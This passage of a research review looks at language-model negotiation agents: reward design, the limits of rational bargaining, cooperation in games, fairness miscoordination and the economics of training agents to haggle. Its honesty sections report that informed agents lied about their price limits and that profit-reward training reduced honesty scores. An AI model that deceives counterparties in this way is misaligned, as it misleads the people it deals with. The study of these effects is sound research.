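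Reward training reversed nearly all of this. Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which was

*R* = 0.5*P* + 0.5*E* + 0.5*C* + *U*

*P* and *E* measure whether the agent's commands were readable and ran without errors. *C* measures whether the agent bargained consistently, for example by not accepting worse terms than it had already refused. *U* is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

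An agent that does everything correctly and walks away gets a reward of 1.5. If it accepts a deal that gives it only 5% of the surplus, it gets 1.55, so even a very poor deal earns more reward than leaving. A seller that agrees to a price below its own cost gets the same 1.5 as one that walks away. When no good deal was possible, the 8-billion-parameter seller made losing sales to GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after reward training. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem by penalising their buyer up to a full point for losing deals.

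The bias towards closing deals can't be the whole explanation. With failed talks counted as zero, the 8-billion-parameter buyer's average share fell from 0.35 after imitation to 0.14 after reward training, so reward training lowered *U*, one of the things it was supposed to raise. It also lowered *U* in every other case except the 14-billion-parameter seller, whose average rose from 0.29 to 0.40. The points for tidy commands and consistent offers, which make up 1.5 of the possible 2.5, may have outweighed the price. Bergemann and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study and didn't test a corrected reward.

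DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model with no known training in bargaining, but with good tactical advice it could haggle well enough for smaller models to learn from it. This gives some support to the view that bargaining skill is a by-product of general capability.

### Agreeable buyers lost deals as well as money

An agent that concedes quickly can close fewer deals as well as keep less of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues had five untrained frontier models play one another in 15,000 negotiations. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, moving 67% of the way from its last offer to its limit at each step, compared with 47% for o3. It kept 24.3% of the surplus and closed 86.4% of the possible deals, while o3 kept 47.2% and closed 98.0%.

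Bergemann and colleagues conclude that "cooperativeness without strategic backbone" reduces both the deals an agent closes and the surplus it keeps. The evidence is thin, because it comes mostly from Gemini-2.5-Flash as a buyer. The same model did well as a seller, closing 94.9% of deals and keeping 57.6% of the surplus. As a buyer it also negotiated for the fewest rounds, so it may have lost deals because it was impatient rather than too agreeable. Still, the finding matters for developers who reward agents for reaching agreement, since an agent that learns to concede quickly may not even close more deals.

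### A floor under the reward

Poor deals are a worse problem when there are several terms to negotiate, because a deal can be very lopsided without breaking any price limit. *The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission from 2026, proposes a reward that penalises such deals. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on two price-haggling games and two games about dividing items, one of them Deal or No Deal.

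They scored each deal with a number *ρ*. In price games, *ρ* is the buyer's share of the surplus. In item games, it is the agent's points divided by the most it could have got, so an agent that takes everything it values scores 1. One version of the model earned *ρ* for any deal and nothing for failed talks. The other had the same reward in price games, but in item games it earned

- *ρ* if *ρ* was at least 0.4
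- −0.5 if *ρ* was below 0.4
- 0 if there was no deal.

In one game, two campers divided food, water and firewood. The agent trained without a floor conceded repeatedly until it had 11 of a possible 36 points, a *ρ* of 0.31. Before giving in, it wrote in its private reasoning, "Better to accept a slightly worse deal than risk nothing."

Suppose holding out would have given it a 40% chance of 23 points and a 60% chance of no deal. The agent trained with the floor got 23 points in its version of the game.

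| Action | Expected reward without a floor | Expected reward with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 11 points | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 |
| Hold out for 23 points | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The agent should accept the offer if there is no floor. Otherwise, it should hold out for a better offer and leave if there is no hope of getting one.

The researchers present the floor as a way to teach agents about their BATNA. But in these games an agent that walks away gets no points, so a deal worth 11 points is better than its BATNA. The floor therefore trains the agent to refuse some deals it would be better off accepting. This can still help, because an agent willing to walk away may get a better offer, but the floor is a bargaining tactic built into the reward, not a measure of the agent's alternatives.

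In Deal or No Deal, the agent trained without a floor reached a deal in 90% of its talks, with an average *ρ* of 0.55 per deal, while the agent trained with a floor reached a deal in 78%, with an average of 0.70. If failed talks count as zero, the averages are 0.50 and 0.55, so the lost deals offset much of the gain in quality. In the camping game, both agents averaged 0.58 per deal, and the one without a floor closed slightly more deals.

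The biggest difference was in a price game, where the floor didn't apply. When buying Amazon products, the agent trained with a floor averaged 0.80 and the agent trained without one averaged 0.47. The researchers suggest that the first agent made lower opening offers because it had learned in the item games to be willing to walk away. But they trained only one model with each reward, so the gap could also be due to chance differences between the two runs.

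### Agents that gained from not knowing

A reward based only on profit also leaves out how the agent makes it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied what models say about their limits, first without any training and then after rewarding them for profit.

The researchers had five models that hadn't been trained to bargain negotiate with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The two sides' price limits always allowed a deal. The researchers varied whether both sides knew each other's limits, only one did, or neither did, and ran 80 negotiations per model in each condition.

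According to standard theory, a party that knows the other's limit can take most of the surplus, for example by making a final offer just inside that limit. The models that knew the limit instead left most of the surplus to the other side. The table shows the uninformed side's share, counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | Share for an uninformed buyer | Share for an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
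| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gave way to ambitious offers from the uninformed side. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $2.40 for a bag of rice. A seller that knows this has little reason to ask for more, but one that knows only that the limit is between $2.10 and $3.00 might open at $2.90. A buyer that tries to meet that offer in the middle will then pay more than it would have paid a seller that knew its limit.

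This failure to use valuable information affected recent frontier models as well as a small one. The comparison with theory isn't exact, though, because agents that name prices simultaneously can't make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The researchers say a preliminary test with alternating offers gave similar results.

The informed agents also misled their counterparts. GPT-5.2 scored the agents in every negotiation where at least one side was uninformed. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without misleading. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Their uninformed counterparts were slightly too trusting, averaging between 2.3 and 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically.

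Despite this, the informed agents kept only 28% to 42% of the surplus. Their lies didn't make up for their weak offers, though they might have done even worse if they had been honest. An individual lie could still coincide with a good result. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread claimed it couldn't go below $2.30. It sold the loaf for $2.30 and got 74% of the surplus. In PieArena, too, models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly larger shares.

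### Profit rewards and honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with its private reasoning switched off, using the GRPO algorithm and a variant called CISPO. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In most runs they trained only the buyer or only the seller, against an untrained copy that didn't know the trained agent's limit.

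| Trained side | Algorithm | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

These price gains are large, and no part of the reward concerned lying. But training also lowered the sellers' deal rate, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. The seller trained with CISPO got an average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer usually did worse than if it had refused to trade. The reward encouraged this, because the seller received a reward above 1 for any price over the buyer's limit. Liu and colleagues' training had prevented the untrained side from making such mistakes.

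The researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself. This produced a tougher seller rather than a fair compromise. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the two sides closed fewer deals in the CISPO version, so the share of the available surplus they realised fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

Some of the fall in honesty may come from how the judge interpreted tough offers. In one example, an untrained seller opened at $5.50 for a bag of salt and said it wanted a fair price. After training in both roles, the model asked for $7.00 in almost the same words, and the buyer paid $6.50, above its limit of $6.17. The judge's honesty rating for the seller fell from 2 to 0, possibly because the judge treated the high price as dishonest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that training changed the offers more than the language.

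The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers scored the attempts at each negotiation. In the main runs, they ranked the attempts from worst to best and trained on the ranks. When they used the raw profits instead, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18 rather than 0.36, while the price shift shrank only from 0.46 to 0.40. So developers may be able to get most of the profit with less of the dishonesty, but they would have to measure both.

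### New opponents and new kinds of deal

A company's agent will meet many counterparties, so it needs skills that work on opponents it hasn't practised against. Bergemann and colleagues tested this with o3-mini, which their Qwen models had never faced in training. The gains from imitation carried over. The 8-billion-parameter buyer's share rose from 0.11 to 0.36, almost as high as against GPT-4.1, but it fell back to 0.12 after reward training.

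*The Art of Saying No* trained its agents against a frozen copy of the original Qwen model, then tested them against GPT-5.4. It also tested them on a game they had never practised, job interviews with five terms. The table shows the average *ρ* in completed deals. A negative value means the buyer paid more than its budget on average.

| Game | Qwen opponent: untrained | No floor | Floor | GPT-5.4 opponent: untrained | No floor | Floor |
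|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon prices | −0.56 | 0.47 | 0.80 | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Craigslist prices | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Camping supplies | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Job interview | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In bargaining over Amazon products, a trained buyer that had kept 80% of the surplus against its practice partner kept almost none against GPT-5.4. It still opened at about a third of its budget, but GPT-5.4 resisted, and the buyer ended up paying close to its full budget. An untrained GPT-5.4 buyer kept 27% of the surplus against the same seller. The training transferred better in the item games, where the trained agent matched or beat GPT-5.4.

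This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results, in which a Qwen buyer of the same size, also trained on Amazon products, did much better than GPT-5.4 against a GPT-5.4 seller. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' buyer trained on about three times as many negotiations over Amazon products as the agent in *The Art of Saying No*, whose training also covered three other games. The two teams also used different prompts and training settings, so the cause is unclear.

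The job interviews are weaker evidence of transfer than the researchers claim. Nine of the ten untrained models in their table, including the one they started from, got a higher *ρ* against the Qwen opponent than the agent trained with a floor. The researchers write that this agent trailed only two other models. Its deal rate did improve, from 57% to 83%, and with failed talks counted as zero, its average *ρ* rose from 0.40 to 0.58. The training therefore helped the agent reach agreements in a new kind of negotiation but didn't get it better terms.

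Miceli-Barone and colleagues changed what each side knew, but didn't test new opponents. They had trained their buyer with GRPO only in negotiations where it knew the seller's limit and the seller didn't know the buyer's. When neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer still shifted the price in its favour by 0.21 of the surplus, a little less than half the original effect.

### What a company would have to get right

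The failures so far don't show that a well-funded developer would fail, because they come from small projects with one or two training opponents. *The Art of Saying No* puts the computing cost of both its training runs and all its tests at about $250. At that price, a company could try dozens of rewards and practise against many opponents, which Bergemann and colleagues also recommend.

Deciding what to reward is the harder part. A company that buys from suppliers can often work out its real BATNA from a rival's quote and use it in place of a fixed floor of 0.4. It is much harder to estimate what the company loses when a customer discovers a lie, or when a supplier stops answering after a year of hard bargaining. If the reward leaves out these losses, training can improve the agent's score while making the agent worse for the company.

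Developers of general assistants have another reason to be cautious about bargaining training. The same model also writes code and gives advice, and the training could make it worse at those tasks or less honest with its own user. None of these three studies tested for either effect. The risk is smaller for a company that trains a separate model only for haggling.

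## Why skilled agents can still fail to agree

A company's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent may both be well trained and still fail to make deals that would benefit both companies. More skill wouldn't prevent all of these failures, because even perfectly rational bargainers sometimes fail to agree.

### The most that rational bargainers can achieve

In the bicycle example, suppose the buyer's and seller's limits could each be anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. Each side knows its own limit but only the odds for the other's. This buyer would pay up to $60 and this seller would accept as little as $40, so a deal would create $20 of joint surplus. But a buyer who offers the full $60 gains nothing, so it makes sense to offer less and risk losing the bicycle. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than $40. If both do this, they may never agree on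 a price.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can eliminate this problem when both limits are private, the ranges of possible limits overlap, each side pursues its own interest, and either can refuse to take part. Under these conditions, some trades that would benefit both sides will fail unless an outsider subsidises them. Extra rounds or better arguments can't prevent this, because the proof covers every possible set of rules. In the bicycle example, the subsidy would have to be at least $16.67 per negotiation, which is as much as the trades are worth on average.

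The best procedure for this example is a simple one that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. When both play their best strategies, the prices in dollars are

buyer's offer = ⅔*v* + 8.33

seller's demand = ⅔*c* + 25

where *v* is the buyer's limit and *c* is the seller's. The buyer with a limit of $60 offers $48.33 and the seller with a limit of $40 demands $51.67, so they lose a deal worth $20. If the seller's limit were $30, the seller would demand $45 and they would trade at $46.67. In general, they trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would create more joint surplus on average.

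To see how much this loses, measure the limits from 0 to 1 and let *d* be the gap between *v* and *c*. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a gap *d* is 1 − *d*. The average gains are then

if every worthwhile trade happens: ∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6

if trade requires a gap of at least ¼: ∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from ¼ to 1 = 9/64

The second figure is about 84% of the first. The best possible bargainers would close only 56% of the worthwhile deals, but the ones they missed would be the least valuable.

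Kang and Vondrák (2019) compare perfect bargaining with a fixed price of $50 that each side can only accept or refuse, in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*. The fixed price captures 75% of the possible gains, and perfect bargaining captures only about nine percentage points more. Bargaining skill can have a much larger effect on how the parties divide the gains.

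The 84% figure applies only when the limits are spread evenly over the same range. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, so a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. Kang and Vondrák prove that if both limits come from the same distribution, the right fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains. According to *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024), researchers showed in 2022 that some constant fraction of the gains is achievable even without that condition.

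### Judging agents by this limit

When Deng and colleagues had two copies of Gemini haggle, the agents captured 92.7% of the possible joint surplus. This is above the theoretical maximum for a continuous range of limits, but each side had only ten possible limits, which raises the maximum to about 92%. The agents therefore did roughly as well as rational bargainers could. The comparison is loose, because the theorem assumes that each side knows how likely the other's possible limits are.

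The agents still failed differently from ideal bargainers, who would have missed about a quarter of the possible deals, all with small gains. Gemini missed about 8% of the deals and 7% of the surplus, so the deals it missed were almost as valuable as the average one, which makes its failures look more like mistakes than calculated risks.

The theorem also changes how we should interpret the 30-billion-parameter buyer that Liu and colleagues trained. It lost a quarter of its possible deals with GPT-5.4, but a self-interested agent should accept some risk of failure in return for better prices. Two agents that close every possible deal may be conceding or revealing more than is good for the people they represent. A fair test would compare agents with the best result possible given the test's limits and information, not with 100%.

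That maximum can be 100% when only one side has private information. In Liang and Xu's supply contract, only the retailer knew demand, and perfectly rational parties would have created all the available surplus.

### Four causes of costly conflict

Private information is only one reason rational parties fail to reach deals that would benefit them all. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe four causes of conflict in a 2022 series that includes the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* The table gives an everyday example of each.

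| Cause | Example | Could greater capability remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A seller really does have high costs but can't prove it | Yes, if agents can disclose facts that others can check |
| Commitment problems | A buyer won't pay in advance because the seller might not deliver | Yes, if agents can make binding promises |
| Miscoordination | Each side locks in a demand for 60%, expecting the other to give way | Disclosure and binding promises aren't enough |
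| Conflict-seeking preferences | One side enjoys seeing the other lose | Disclosure and binding promises aren't enough |

Someone who holds the by-product view could reply that capable agents will learn to disclose information and make credible commitments. People can't show one another their thoughts, but two software agents might let a neutral program inspect their instructions. The program could then check whether a deal is possible and propose a price.

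This would help only if users gave their agents honest instructions. A company that expects the program to read its agent's price limit has a reason to give the agent a false one. The agents could then be open with each other while their users still bluffed. To prevent this, the program would have to verify the facts behind the limit, such as a supplier's real costs.

Clifton and colleagues raise two other obstacles. If AIs are competing for power, any of them may put itself at risk by adopting tools that make it more transparent. Verifying what a complex agent will do may also require too much computation. Both obstacles support the "Capabilities aren't Sufficient" condition that Clifton argues for.

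Two AIs could still miscoordinate even if they had no private information and could make fully credible commitments, as DiGiovanni assumes in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). One might commit to taking at least 50% of a resource before learning that the other has committed to taking 70%. An AI could avoid this by waiting to see the other's commitment, but the other could exploit this by committing to a high demand first. An AI might therefore deliberately avoid learning the other's demand, to show that early demands can't influence it. If both do this, neither learns the other's demand until it is too late.

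The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a more flexible promise, in which an AI demands 60% unless it finds that the other AI's demand is incompatible. This doesn't reliably help either, since the other AI may demand more because it expects the first to back down. DiGiovanni doesn't estimate how often such failures would happen, and his model leaves out reputation, which gives agents that deal with each other repeatedly a reason to be reasonable.

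### Reasoning models that kept their points

Some experiments have tested how models behave when they can't make binding agreements. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't. In its public goods game, four players each have 100 points and choose whether to keep them or contribute them to a group project. The project doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four.

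A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so each does better by keeping its points. But each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes and only 100 if nobody does. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to give its 100 points to the other, who receives 200. The table shows how many times out of 100 the models cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

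| Models | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in ways other than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within one model. When they made GPT-4o write out 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also lowered cooperation.

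When the game lasts only one round, keeping the points is the most profitable choice, so it isn't a sign of poor skill. It is harder to defend when the same players meet repeatedly, because cooperating now can encourage others to cooperate later. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4os gained an average of 3,932 points out of an apparent maximum of 4,000, while groups of four o1s gained only 740. The players knew they might meet again but not how many rounds there would be.

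In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then became less cooperative, and groups with more o1 agents earned less in total. Choosing a reasoning model could therefore benefit one user but leave everyone worse off if all users did the same.

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human preferences makes models generous by default, while reasoning methods, which they trace partly to programs that play poker, encourage a competitive outlook. They didn't test this explanation. Reasoning doesn't always make a model much less cooperative, as Claude's results show.

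The games are a poor guide to ordinary trade, because the players couldn't talk, sign a contract or pay on delivery. When models could negotiate an agreement, as in Hakimov and colleagues' games, reasoning often improved their joint results. Li and Shirado tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may behave differently. The experiments still show that better reasoning alone won't solve a commitment problem, and that agents also need a way to bind themselves.

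### Fair agents that can't agree on what is fair

Training an agent to cooperate can cause miscoordination. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents trained separately with different ideas of fairness. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and they gain only if they choose the same one.

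| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Bach gives the highest total, 5 points. Stravinsky is best for whichever player is worse off. Using a single coin toss to choose between them gives the players 3 and 1.5 points on average. These averages have the highest product, so the coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution. A developer could reasonably choose any of the three as the fair outcome, but an agent trained to expect Bach and one trained to expect Stravinsky will get nothing when they play each other.

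Stastny and colleagues trained small neural networks with two reinforcement learning methods. One method trains an agent to follow a chosen standard of fairness and to punish a partner that seems to cheat. The other sets no explicit standard but has each agent take into account how its partner is learning. They then paired agents both with the partners they had trained with and with agents from separate training runs.

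In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, there is one obvious way to cooperate, and agents from separate runs usually found it. In the concert game and a second coin game, where several outcomes could count as fair, the agents did slightly worse with partners that had the same standard of fairness and much worse with partners that had a different one.

The second coin game takes place on a grid. Two agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by reaching it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each "disagreement coin" has a colour, and only the agent of that colour can take it. Agents that want the highest total always go for the cooperation coins. Agents that dislike inequality sometimes let the worse-off one take a disagreement coin.

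The table shows results for the method that punishes cheating. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. The last row and column show a modified agent that can switch standards.

| First agent's standard | Second agent wants highest total | Second agent wants less inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
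| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same standard of fairness did well together, but one of the two mixed pairings collapsed. Stastny and colleagues say that agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. This could explain why only one mixed pairing collapsed. If the agent that benefits more from the cooperation coins wants the highest total, it will punish a partner that takes disagreement coins to reduce the inequality. If the standards are swapped, each agent follows the standard that favours its partner, so neither has much reason to punish.

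Accepting either standard prevented the collapse but let partners exploit the agent, since a stubborn partner can always insist on the outcome it prefers. In the concert game, player 2 gets 1 point per round instead of 2 if it gives way to a partner that insists on Bach.

An agent can't be both safe from exploitation and good at cooperating with everyone. Suppose player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 insists on Stravinsky. If player 1 could average more than the 2 points it would get by agreeing to Stravinsky, it would gain by being stubborn, and player 2 would be exploitable. For the same reason, player 1 is safe only if player 2 can't average more than the 1 point it would get by agreeing to Bach. So if both players are safe, neither does better than it would by agreeing to its less preferred concert, and in practice both may do far worse.

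These results are a problem for both views of bargaining skill. The agents failed because of how their developers had trained them to cooperate, so more specific training isn't always better. This problem is more likely if the commercial-training view is right, because companies that train agents separately may give them incompatible standards. The results also show that a skilled agent that is willing to cooperate can still fail with an unfamiliar partner, so general ability may not be enough either.

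The problem may be less common among language models. The agents in this study couldn't talk, whereas language models can discuss what would be fair. Language models have also learned from similar text, which may give them shared conventions such as splitting the difference. But the study's agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and real negotiators would have to infer them.

### Making failure less costly

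Agents that can't always agree could still agree in advance to make failure less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The computer scientists Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two sides that replace a war over territory with a lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

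A lawsuit can work in the same way. Suppose two companies are fighting over $100,000. Company A demands $70,000 and company B demands $50,000, so they can't settle. In court, A would have a 60% chance of winning the whole sum, and each company would spend $20,000 on lawyers. They could instead keep their demands and agree that if the talks fail, a lottery with the same odds will decide who gets the money.

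| If the talks fail | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Lottery | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

Both companies are $20,000 better off on average, even though they still disagree about what would be fair.

But the lottery could also make them bargain harder. Without it, Company A would prefer a $50,000 settlement to going to court, but with the lottery available it would hold out for at least $60,000. Company B might therefore refuse the lottery to keep A's demands down. To solve this, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes "participation independence", which means that each side makes the same demands it would make if the other refused to take part. The companies might also disagree about the lottery itself, for example if B wanted even odds.

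Macé and colleagues describe conditions under which self-interested agents would each choose to adopt a safe Pareto improvement. The agents must know each other's payoffs, commit independently, and be able to verify each other's commitments, perhaps by reading code. Each must also believe that adopting the improvement won't make the other bargain more aggressively. They can then ensure that each gets at least as much as in its least preferred efficient deal. That may be no better than giving in completely, but it rules out a conflict that leaves everyone worse off than giving in would.

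In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. It still considers the problem worth studying because AIs or their developers could rule out these improvements by mistake, for instance if an AI makes a rigid commitment too early. The Center also says it is unclear whether general progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, which directly casts doubt on the by-product view.

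The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether they suggest safe Pareto improvements when these would clearly help. It also plans to test whether models understand safe Pareto improvements and know which parts of the theory are still disputed. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

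The Center has only anecdotal evidence so far that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. It plans to test whether such material improves models' behaviour in negotiations. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future AIs from the results.

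## What developers have had reason to train for

The commercial-training view predicts that developers will reward agents for the outcomes of deals once doing so pays. Whether it pays depends on how much better a trained agent does in each deal, how many deals it makes, and how much of the improvement reaches whoever paid for the training. Over a given period, training is worthwhile if

*kNG* > *E* + *C* + *H*

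Here *G* is the average gain per deal to the agent's user, *N* is the number of deals, and *k* is the fraction of the gain that the company paying for the training can keep. *E* is the cost of the practice environments (the simulated settings, tasks and scoring programs), *C* is the cost of computing, and *H* is the cost of any harm to the model's other abilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a general assistant haggles over 25 million purchases a year, which is similar to the number of eBay listings used in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020), one of the largest studies of real bargaining. Suppose also that each purchase has a joint surplus of $10, and that training raises the buyer's average share by 0.10, with failed talks counted as zero. This increase is less than half the lead that Liu and colleagues' trained buyer had over GPT-5.4 against an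 unfamiliar seller. Users would then gain $25 million a year. If the developer can keep 5% of this through fees or extra subscriptions, it would earn $1.25 million.

The environments would cost less than that. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, and they report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At $1,000 each, 500 negotiation tasks would cost $500,000.

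Computing may cost more than the tasks themselves. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that a frontier developer would soon spend about $2,400 on computing for each task:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × 5 reuses × $15 per million tokens = $2,400

Erdil and colleagues' estimate may be high, because they build such tasks for a living and were arguing that developers should pay more for them. The estimate also assumes long pieces of work, whereas haggling over a bicycle might take 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At that length, computing would cost $48 per task, or $24,000 for all 500.

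Harm to the model's other abilities is the hardest cost to estimate and could be the largest. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose $1 million a year if its model became slightly worse at writing code and 0.01% of that revenue went to competitors as a result. The table compares this developer with a large company that trains a small, separate model to do its own purchasing.

| | General assistant | Company's own purchasing agent |
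|---|---|---|
| Deals per year | 25 million | 1 million |
| Joint surplus per deal | $10 | $20 |
| Rise in the agent's share | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total gain to users | $25 million | $2 million |
| Fraction kept by whoever pays for training | 5% | 100% |
| Income from training | $1.25 million | $2 million |
| Tasks and computing | $0.52 million | $0.52 million |
| Harm to other work | $1 million | None |
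| Result in the first year | −$0.27 million | +$1.48 million |

The purchasing company comes out ahead with far fewer deals, because it keeps the whole gain and doesn't put any other product at risk. Different assumptions could easily reverse the result for the general assistant, which would make about $1 million in the first year if it kept 10% of the gain. Still, the incentive to train bargainers is probably stronger for large buyers, and for software firms that serve them, than for developers of general models.

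### Online shops mostly post their prices

The assumption of 25 million haggled purchases may be too high, because an agent can't haggle if the seller won't. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, made this point in response to Project Deal. Most online purchases have a fixed price, and bargaining now happens mainly in places such as eBay offers, Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist.

The new technical standards for AI shopping follow the same pattern. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard, which the payments company created with OpenAI and Meta, that lets an assistant such as ChatGPT place an order directly with a shop's software. According to the protocol's site, the agent can create, update, look up, complete or cancel a checkout session. The shop's software replies with the "authoritative" state of the cart, including the total.

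OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* allows a user to change the items, shipping or discounts during checkout. So a buyer's agent could add a lock to an order for a $60 bicycle or enter a discount code, but none of the five steps lets it offer $45 for the bicycle.

*Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) introduced Google's rival standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January. The protocol's co-developers now include Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Shopify and Walmart. Its documentation often uses the word "negotiation" to mean that the agent's software and the shop's software compare the features they support, such as carts or order tracking, and use the latest version that both have. Discount codes, promotions and loyalty benefits are the only optional features among the documentation's examples that affect the price.

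Neither standard makes haggling impossible. Other companies can write extensions to the Universal Commerce Protocol, including one that adds counter-offers. Shops may also become more willing to negotiate. One reason they post prices is that haggling with every customer takes staff time, and an agent could do it for a few cents. For now, a developer whose assistant shops through these standards gains more from training it to find the right product and the cheapest seller than from training it to haggle. In one of Barber and Denain's examples of a training task, the model has to search a copy of Airbnb for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates.

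### Pactum's negotiations with suppliers

Companies negotiate much more than shoppers do, and some have used software for it since before ChatGPT existed. Pactum sells a system that negotiates with a large firm's smaller suppliers. Its chief executive, Martin Rand, told Fortune (2021) that the average Fortune 500 company has $240 million tied up in inefficient contracts that are too small for its staff to renegotiate.

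A client sets limits on the terms it will accept, such as discounts and how soon it has to pay. Pactum says its agent then contacts hundreds or thousands of suppliers at once, makes each a proposal based on that supplier's circumstances, and agrees on terms within those limits.

The published results are good, but nearly all of them come from Pactum. Rand told Fortune that Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's later claim that it had negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers simultaneously and saved an average of 3%. Pactum now claims more than 50 large clients with combined spending of $55 billion. Honeywell, one of these clients, has run over 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. Walmart was still using the system at scale in July 2026, according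 to Procurement Magazine (2026).

Pactum also reports "80% supplier engagement" at Honeywell, but the share of suppliers who agreed to a deal may be lower, since a supplier can engage with an offer and then refuse it. In a Walmart campaign on payment terms, Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers preferred its system to a human negotiator. This may be partly because the process was quick and convenient, and partly because the system didn't push very hard.

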